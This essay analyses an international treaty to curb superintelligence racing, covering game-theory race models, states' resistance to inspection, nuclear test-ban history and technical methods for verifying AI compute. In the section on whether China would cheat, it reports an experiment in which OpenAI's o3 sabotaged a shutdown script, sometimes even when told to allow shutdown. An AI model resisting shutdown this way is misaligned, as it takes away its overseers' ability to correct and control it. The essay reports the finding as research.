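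Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. In their example, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table swaps these last two numbers, but their argument works only in this order.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which assume that governments already regard a race as disastrous.

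*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so slowing down for safety always makes a state less secure if its rival keeps going. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it can't be used to predict what a government that feared one would do. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, governments weigh the advantage of being first against the perceived risk. They tend to race when the advantage is larger, and may still race when the risk is larger, though cooperation is then more stable.

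Roussel and colleagues calculate how large the perceived cost of catastrophe must be for a pause to suit both sides. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but safely. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology. The model's formulas then give these results:

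- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- If it costs between 1.6 and 8.9 times as much, they are in a stag hunt.
- If it costs more than that, each state pauses even if the other races.

An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose the laggard has a 5% chance of winning if both states pause, and a 19% chance if it races while the leader pauses. It will race unless a catastrophe would be more than about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. In a different model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so the danger comes from a laggard that is both very hostile and close behind.

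The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also assumes that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states and leaves differing beliefs to future work, though these could matter a great deal. Suppose, using the payoffs in the table, that one government puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer to hold back if its rival did, but because its rival will race, it expects −280 from holding back and −200 from racing, so it races too.

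The frightened government might still choose not to race if a second racer made the world more dangerous. With these payoffs, it would do better to stay out if joining the race raised the risk by more than eight percentage points. Otherwise, it might achieve more by persuading its rival of the danger than by sending more inspectors.

### Could reporting make a race more dangerous?

Mandatory reports would show governments how far their rivals have got, which some theorists think could make those governments less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability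 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to willingness to take risks.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, or full safety if the lead is bigger than e. At that level, the runner-up would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk of trying. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level and cannot react to a close rival.

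The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, high enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, otherwise the same | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In each row, the safest case is the one where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. More information is usually worse, but the third row shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all the teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

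A register of chip clusters and advance notice of training runs would give governments some of this information. The model is therefore a warning about agreements that require only reports. If the United States and China told each other how close they were to strong AI but accepted no limits, each might cut its safety work to stay ahead. The danger in the model arises because competitors are free to choose any level of safety they like. A treaty that also capped training runs or required safety tests would restrict that choice. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

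Their result depends partly on assuming that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model so that a weaker state can win by luck. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private, unless a small lead makes victory almost certain. But if American and Chinese developers are only about half a year apart, reports might well reveal a close race.

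Ignorance of a rival's progress has also led to haste. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States favoured speed over safety in building the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states misjudge one another's progress, and that a faster but more transparent race might be more stable. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners and that more speed would make this worse.

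### Would China use a treaty to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They say developers in the United States and allied countries would more or less obey a treaty, because the law there generally backs treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers did not. Since China is behind in both AI models and chips, they argue, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

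Because of this difference between the two countries, a treaty with the same inspections on both sides could restrain the United States but not China. Suppose that American courts, voters and allies would punish cheating so heavily that the United States, if caught, would lose four times what it could gain. Under the compliance condition, a 20% chance of detection would then deter it. If China would lose only a quarter of what it could gain, inspectors would need an 80% chance of catching it.

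One of their precedents is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. In the formula, p was high, but L was close to zero and Germany kept the weapons it had built, so better inspectors would not have solved the problem. Dodge and Hochberg also say that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of complying with arms control treaties.

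One article argues that the United States should deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud computing instead of pursuing a treaty. It cites estimates that US advantages in these areas could last five to ten years, but discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote that part. It also acknowledges that a lot still gets past current controls. A government that struggles to keep chips out of China would have trouble enforcing either this strategy or a treaty.

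Other sceptics doubt that either power would sign. R Street's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* says that no major power will "preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries develop their own AI, although treaties might help against some malicious uses. Ferguson expects neither the United States nor China to accept any limits on AGI, especially while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and private companies are also pursuing it. He discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which a strict treaty could hurt. R Street's objection is strongest against a pause by one country alone, because a treaty can make each state's limits conditional on the others keeping theirs.

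Supporters of a treaty argue that China would have little reason to cheat, because it would lose as much as anyone from a superintelligence it could not control. If its leaders considered the danger great enough, they would break an agreement only if they thought the United States was breaking it too. Dodge and Hochberg do not estimate how dangerous Chinese leaders think superintelligence is, but their article describes an experiment that might worry those leaders. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the model still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg say that results like these suggest that controlling the spread of such technology is extremely important.

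This reply is persuasive only if Chinese leaders believe the danger is high, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. Official statements of concern from Beijing or Washington are weak evidence, because a government can easily make them without believing them. A government might also accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general but trust its own engineers to control it.

Supporters also say that verification is meant for states that do not trust each other. The compliance condition requires a high enough chance of detection and a large enough penalty, not good faith, and each side can judge for itself whether the other faces both. MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors in the same facilities for this reason. AI Frontiers argues that the two countries need not wait for technology that makes cheating impossible, because they could give auditors comprehensive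 access to the major AI companies. Such audits would help with known developers but might miss a secret government project.

China has reason to fear cheating too. The United States has far more computing power, so a hidden American project could advance faster than a hidden Chinese one. China is unlikely to rely on Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American institutions rule out cheating. The Manhattan Project broke no treaty, but it showed that the American government can keep an enormous weapons programme secret.

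A treaty could also fail in China without national leaders ordering anyone to break it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* concludes that a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work. Local officials or companies might evade the rules against the leadership's wishes, and threatening Beijing with penalties would deter them only if Beijing could control them.

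If the United States or China cheated, the main penalty might be that the other country resumes its own work. That threat is useful only if the cheating is detected early. If the American lead is about six months, a Chinese project that went undetected for a year could overtake American developers who had stopped. Inspectors would need enough access to find such a project sooner, and Ferguson expects both governments to see that access as an opportunity for espionage.

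## Why do states resist being inspected?

Even a government that does not intend to cheat worries about espionage. It might accept a cap on training runs and keep to it, but refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres because they could learn other secrets there. To outsiders, its refusal would look the same as that of a state hiding a secret project. Negotiators may therefore persuade a state to accept a limit and still fail to persuade it to admit inspectors.

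### How much can a state safely show?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the second problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to show enough to reassure a rival, but the same access may show the rival what to attack. The compliance condition in the previous section set a minimum chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman add a maximum, above which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

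In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds within one period, such as a year, and τ the chance that the monitors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let G be what the state gains by succeeding rather than facing punishment, k the cost of trying, and S the value that the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. S is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state complies when:

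[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the reward stops if the attempt succeeds or the monitors detect it. The right side is the expected gain from the attempt.

With the invented values S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, monitors need a 33% chance of noticing a secret attempt that has a 10% chance of succeeding in a year. If the attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, they need an 88% chance of noticing it. If inspections with more than a 60% chance of noticing would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, a deal is possible for the slower project, at anywhere between 33% and 60%, but not for the faster one. Better algorithms would push AI towards the second case, because they shorten the time a hidden project needs.

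The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result depends on both sides knowing each other's payoffs, and governments may not know them if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping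 him alive. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that inspections would show that the promise was worthless. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces, which only inspectors could have checked. A government that is behind in AI could refuse inspections for a similar reason. China, for example, might not want the United States to learn exactly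 how short of chips it is.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Germany and Japan, for example, eventually abandoned the naval treaties for political reasons, and no inspection procedure would have stopped them.

### Seven inspections a year or three

States can agree on almost everything else in a treaty and still disagree about inspections, as they did in the talks on a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Distant instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats'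 recollections, a participant says that the United States would not accept any plan without such visits.

The table shows how many inspections a year each side would accept on Soviet territory. Most of the figures come from a chronology in TIME, but those for November 1962 come from the American negotiator, Arthur Dean.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
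| November 1961 | Still demands inspections | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Accepts a partial ban without inspections | None |

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explains that Washington originally wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and for 100 tremors the formula gave 20 inspections. Better instruments later reduced the number of unidentified tremors, so Washington could ask for fewer inspections.

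Dean met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, the day after the American elections of November 1962. Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanding no more than two or three inspections a year, apparently only at Soviet invitation. Dean says he replied that there would have to be nearer eight to ten, and that they must be obligatory. He also argued that three inspections would really be one, because inspectors could never use the last without leaving themselves none for the rest of the year, and after the first there would be a great debate about whether they could use the others.

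The Soviet side remembered the talks differently. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official digest of the diplomatic records, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December to accept what he took to be Dean's offer of two to four inspections. Kennedy answered that Dean had said eight to ten. If Khrushchev sincerely thought he was accepting an American proposal, Kennedy's reply must have looked to him like bad faith.

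The gap between three and seven inspections mattered, though neither number could give certainty. Suppose a year brought 60 suspicious tremors, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. The chance of reaching at least one test would be 23% with three inspections, 47% with seven, and 69% with 12. Real inspectors would have had clues and done better. But seismology can't be used to show that 47% is enough and 23% is not. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point in applying the episode to AI. Each government had made a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept.

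A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and nobody knew how hard that would be in practice. Opponents of a test ban could exploit that doubt. Daley, drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, describes how critics made the assumptions most favorable to evasion, then treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject a ban.

Khrushchev said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, and that American controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". His fear had some basis, since the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in 1960. But the Soviets may have had other reasons to resist. The American participant in the oral history thought that in 1957 they didn't really want the ban they were proposing. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing.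 Governments that dislike a limit can argue about inspectors instead of saying so, and it is hard to tell from the record how much of this dispute was sincere.

In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to seek the broadest nuclear test ban he could get. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on the first day Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and his British colleague saw no use in arguing and proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where no inspectors were needed. The negotiators initialled the treaty ten days later, and it entered into force in October. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty largely to isolate China, which would not join.

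The treaty did not ban underground tests, and in August American officials began preparing a series of larger ones. An AI agreement reached in the same way would probably restrict giant data centres, which satellites can see, but not smaller or hidden projects. Better algorithms would make those projects more dangerous every year.

### Is AI harder to inspect than missiles or reactors?

The trade-off's severity depends partly on the technology. In 2023, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared technologies on two scales, and Daley applies their work to AI. The first scale is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

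| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible, with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: agreements possible, with intrusive inspections | Satellites since the 1970s, drones, cyber weapons: agreements nearly always fail |

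States may resist inspection when proving that a technology is civilian would require disclosures they consider too risky. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk. Yet by 1987 the two governments had agreed to missile inspections.

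AI seems to belong in the same category as satellites. The same chips can train a customer service model or a model that plans cyberattacks, and the two differ only in code and data, which satellites cannot photograph. Converting a civilian system to military use may take only new instructions or a little more training. Companies and armed forces are also adopting AI for many purposes at once. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail, and suggest that states restrict harmful behaviour instead of the technology. But other states could then respond only after the harm, which would be useless against an AI that had already escaped control.

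But the proposals for controlling strong AI don't depend on separating military from civilian work. MIRI's cap on training runs, for instance, applies to both, so inspectors would need to recognise a large run, which is easier than recognising a military one. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they need thousands of chips, a lot of power and elaborate cooling, but also do many permitted kinds of work. Coe and Vaynman mention a parallel from the 1920s, when the powers could have avoided inspecting one another's armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody could have hidden a car industry, but the powers would have had to do without cars. A blanket limit on AI simplifies inspection in the same way, but governments may refuse it because of its economic cost.

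The second scale remains a problem under any of these rules, because even an inspector who only wants to measure the size of a run needs physical or electronic access to a building where other work is going on.

### What could inspectors of AI learn?

States may resist inspection because inspectors could steal their model weights, which may be the most valuable thing in a facility. An inspector can't leave with a missile, but anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training methods are almost as exposed, because an expert might remember a good idea after reading the code once. A few such ideas could be worth much of the American lead over China. They could also help states outside the agreement, so careless inspections might cause the proliferation that the agreement is meant to prevent.

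Large data centres also process other people's information. A cloud company might be training a model in one hall and handling hospital records or bank transactions in the next. Customers who thought foreign officials could see their data might move to a competitor in a country with weaker rules.

Intelligence agencies and armed forces have more to lose from inspection. Daley notes that a monitor checking a training run could learn which sites do national security work, how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Less intrusive checks at such sites, as in MIRI's draft, would protect these secrets but make the sites the obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

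A register of data centres would also give their locations, and a weaker state may see it as a list of targets, especially if the leading powers have threatened to bomb data centres that break the rules. Coe and Vaynman use a similar fear to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. However, some data centre locations are already public, and large sites are hard to hide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases, though both of them could retaliate if attacked.

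Even summary data can reveal sensitive information. Repeated reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs big experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An adversary could combine these with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until better AI can analyse them. Better analysis therefore helps inspectors catch cheats but also makes every disclosure riskier. Daley fears a vicious circle in which this risk leads states to share less, opponents at home point to the remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

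### Can a government open private companies to foreigners?

Many governments object to inspection because they dislike giving foreign officials authority on their soil, whatever those officials might find. Baker includes respect for sovereignty among the pressures on nuclear verification talks, along with privacy rights and reluctance to pass new laws. The last two are especially difficult for AI because private companies own so much of the equipment.

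The American government cannot simply promise access to property it doesn't own. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that even a workplace safety inspector generally needs a warrant if the business objects.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 shows how the US Congress has limited inspections. Officials first ask the owner of a site for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they must get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires them to show a judge probable cause. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, but the Act goes further. It lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not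 give its members, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

A similar law for AI could make challenge inspections slow or impossible. If China suspected a secret training run at an American company, American officials might have to persuade a judge using Chinese intelligence, which China might not want to share. A forbidden run on a thousand H100s could finish during a month of litigation. If the company won in court, China might also see the ruling as a trick by the American government.

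Congress could reduce the problem by making inspection a condition of a licence to operate a large AI cluster. American courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but it is uncertain whether they would treat AI companies the same way. A President's power to refuse inspections would be harder to deal with, because other states would probably demand the same power.

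### Ways of showing less

Diplomats have tried to reduce the trade-off by controlling what inspectors see. Under managed access, inspectors enter a site, but the host may protect things unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state facing a challenge inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The state can also ask inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of visiting them all. These methods suit a chemical plant, where inspectors usually don't need to check the computers. In a data centre, inspectors have come to check the computers, so the host can't simply switch them off.

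An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only the answer to an agreed question, such as yes or no. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles used something close to this. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own plants. It then proposed a sensor for a single production site, which would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that some cheating might go undetected.

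For AI, the question might be whether a cluster had carried out a training run above the limit. A yes-or-no answer would give inspectors one bit of information. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights contains eight trillion bits, so daily answers could never reveal the weights. But if inspectors could choose their questions, ten answers would be enough to pick out one possibility among 1,024, such as the approximate number of chips at a secret site. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

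They would also have to trust the device. The host will worry that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors will worry that the host has rigged it to say no. Daley wants the parties to test in advance how much each method leaks, including when someone repeats queries or combines the answers with other data, and to let the inspected state audit what leaves the site. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he warns that nobody has shown that this would work across a whole regime against a determined state. (Whether chips can produce reliable answers in the first place is a technical question for the next section.)

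Baker is more optimistic. If engineers can develop private and secure ways to check chips, he thinks the remaining fears would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. He recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as nuclear inspectors did when they moved from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. This approach gives governments and companies time to get used to inspections, but a slow start is much riskier if strong AI may be only a few years away.

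Carl Shulman's machine inspector, able to report only violations, would be an information barrier that could also exercise judgement. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party that reported only violations could in principle avoid the trade-off, but that each state may doubt its impartiality or fear that the other side has infiltrated it. Unlike a human inspector, an AI cannot be bribed, and the parties could erase its memory after each visit. But whoever trained it might have built in a bias or a way to leak secrets, and nobody can yet reliably rule that out by examining a model's weights. The host might also feed it false data.

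Suppose both sides trusted the inspector and it reported a violation. The accused government would deny the violation, and other states would ask for evidence before imposing sanctions or resuming their own work. The inspector could not provide any, because the evidence would consist of the secrets it was designed to keep.

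## Could inspectors tell whether a state was complying?

Many of the instruments inspectors would need to collect evidence of cheating do not exist yet. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared chips exist and stay where they are, confirm what those chips compute, and find any undeclared chips.

Two reports describe most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if either was willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for methods that would also protect the inspected side's secrets. Both reports conclude that states could verify an agreement, but that most of the technical methods need much more research first. Delaying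 that research could make an agreement harder to reach, because *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. The field is still small. A meeting on these methods in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

| Task | Method | Readiness |
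|---|---|---|
| **Count declared chips** | Register, site visits, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites; proposed for AI chips |
| | Chips that prove their location remotely | Proposed; existing chips are probably too easy to tamper with |
| **Check what they compute** | Repeating samples of declared work | Demonstrated for running some models; proposed for large training runs |
| | Recording network traffic | Proposed |
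| | Slowing the connections between groups of chips | Proposed, with mostly existing technology |
| | Measuring power use | Promising in research for a rough sorting of work; proposed for exact accounting |
| | Security features inside chips | Demonstrated in a small pilot; probably not secure against a state |
| **Find undeclared chips** | Tracking chips from the factory | Proposed |
| | Satellite images and intelligence | In use for other weapons |
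| | Whistleblowers and interviews | In use for other laws and agreements; proposed for an AI treaty |

### Counting the declared chips

Inspectors would start from a register of chips like the one in MIRI's draft. They would visit the listed sites, check that a random sample of chips is there, and install cameras and seals to show whether anybody moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register within a year if they wanted to.

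Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a state has removed 100 chips from a data centre that should hold 10,000. If inspectors look for 300 of the listed chips, chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the state has removed only 16, the most that MIRI would leave unregistered, the chance falls to 39%. Inspectors would then have to check about 1,700 chips for a 95% chance.

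Inspectors could track new AI chips more easily than those already in use. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher suggests that about three of them make nearly all the main processors, though he calls this speculative. Inspectors could record every chip that leaves these factories and follow it to a data centre. But millions of chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Scher thinks inspectors could easily find the large data centres, because companies advertise them, but he is unsure about the small ones. A government could order owners to report their chips, and most companies would probably obey, but foreign inspectors would struggle to confirm that they had done so.

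Inspectors might also locate chips from a distance. A server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, and servers in several places could narrow the location further. However, anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect the key from a state that owns them. They thought new chips with better protection were at least two years away. Developing a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case for existing machines might take one or two years, and installing it might take another year.

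### Checking what the chips compute

An inspector standing beside a rack of chips can't see what they are computing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It works roughly like this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
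2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, retrieve their snapshots and ask the developer which training run each one came from.
4. To test the answer, inspectors start from one saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they get the next copy.

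As with counting chips, a small random sample is enough to expose large-scale cheating. But a state might be able to invent a record that passes the test without doing the training. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to rule this out. Inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest building a special data centre, perhaps in a neutral country. Convincing both sides that nobody in the supply chain had tampered with its chips might take years.

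Newer designs try to do without a computer that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but stops matching if anybody alters them. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later choose some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility.

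Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds that the two sides could repeat the sampled work separately and compare results. He wants a system that costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors and that states could install within weeks or months. The system is still only a design. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of it, repeats his warning that many parts need extensive work.

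Repeating a computation exactly can be difficult because chips may round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order. In an online discussion of his draft, Cankaya argues that developers have largely solved this for inference (running a finished model). A critic replies that training is much harder, and that making all training software repeatable would slow honest work as well. Cankaya would begin with inference and audit finished models until the methods for training are ready. This leaves a serious gap in an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training, because the weights already exist by the time of the audit.

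False alarms are another problem. Random checks can deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single discovery would expose it. But this works only if an alarm usually means cheating. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it screened one million a day and one in 100,000 set off a false alarm, a fully compliant state would face ten false alarms a day, or more than 3,600 a year. Inspectors might start to ignore them, and real cheating could go unnoticed. Cankaya wants the two sides to find the usual causes of error in advance and agree on how each investigation would proceed, but he has not yet worked out the procedure.

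Inspectors must also check whether the chips did any undeclared work. They could subtract the hours of declared work from the hours the chips were available and see whether enough time remains for a forbidden run. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or nearly 10% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chips' time to rule one out. With 100,000 H100s, they would have to account for more than 99%. Power meters could help, but Baker and colleagues warn that outside measurements are imprecise and best suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

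Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical, without looking at the computations, by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. When many groups train a model together, they exchange huge amounts of data after each step, whereas a finished model that answers questions sends out only text. For a model with a trillion weights, the groups might have to exchange two terabytes after each step. This would take 23 days over a connection that carries one megabyte a second, but the same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of text every second.

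Scher and Thiergart like this method because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. Their example uses groups of 128 chips, but 128 H100s working alone could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days. To enforce a training threshold as low as MIRI's, inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections.

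Security features inside the chips could give the most exact answers. One of them, Confidential Computing, lets a chip run a program approved by both sides and sign the result without revealing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attack by a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module certified to a high security level. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

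### Finding hidden sites

Nobody knew how much equipment strong AI would take when McGinnis and other early writers expected it to be easy to develop in secret. Today's leading models take a great deal of equipment. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, which would draw about 174 megawatts. A site that size needs a large power supply and cooling plant, which satellites can photograph.

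But a state could spread a run over many smaller sites at some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart believe it could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, since about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts and most data centres do no AI work. They think a search for hidden buildings might succeed if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would draw about 60 megawatts. But the computing power that chips deliver per watt grows roughly 1.6-fold each year, so five years later the same computing power would need only about 6 megawatts.

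Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of buildings. Inspectors would take the number of chips that factories have made, subtract those they have found and those whose destruction they have confirmed, and search for the rest. The world's stock in May 2026 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so a 1% error in the count would hide 200,000, more than enough to repeat Grok 4's training. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for chips smuggled into China alone differ by more than a million H100-equivalents. A thousand H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, would fall well within that margin. Good accounting might reveal a secret project as large as today's biggest training runs, but probably not one slightly above MIRI's limit.

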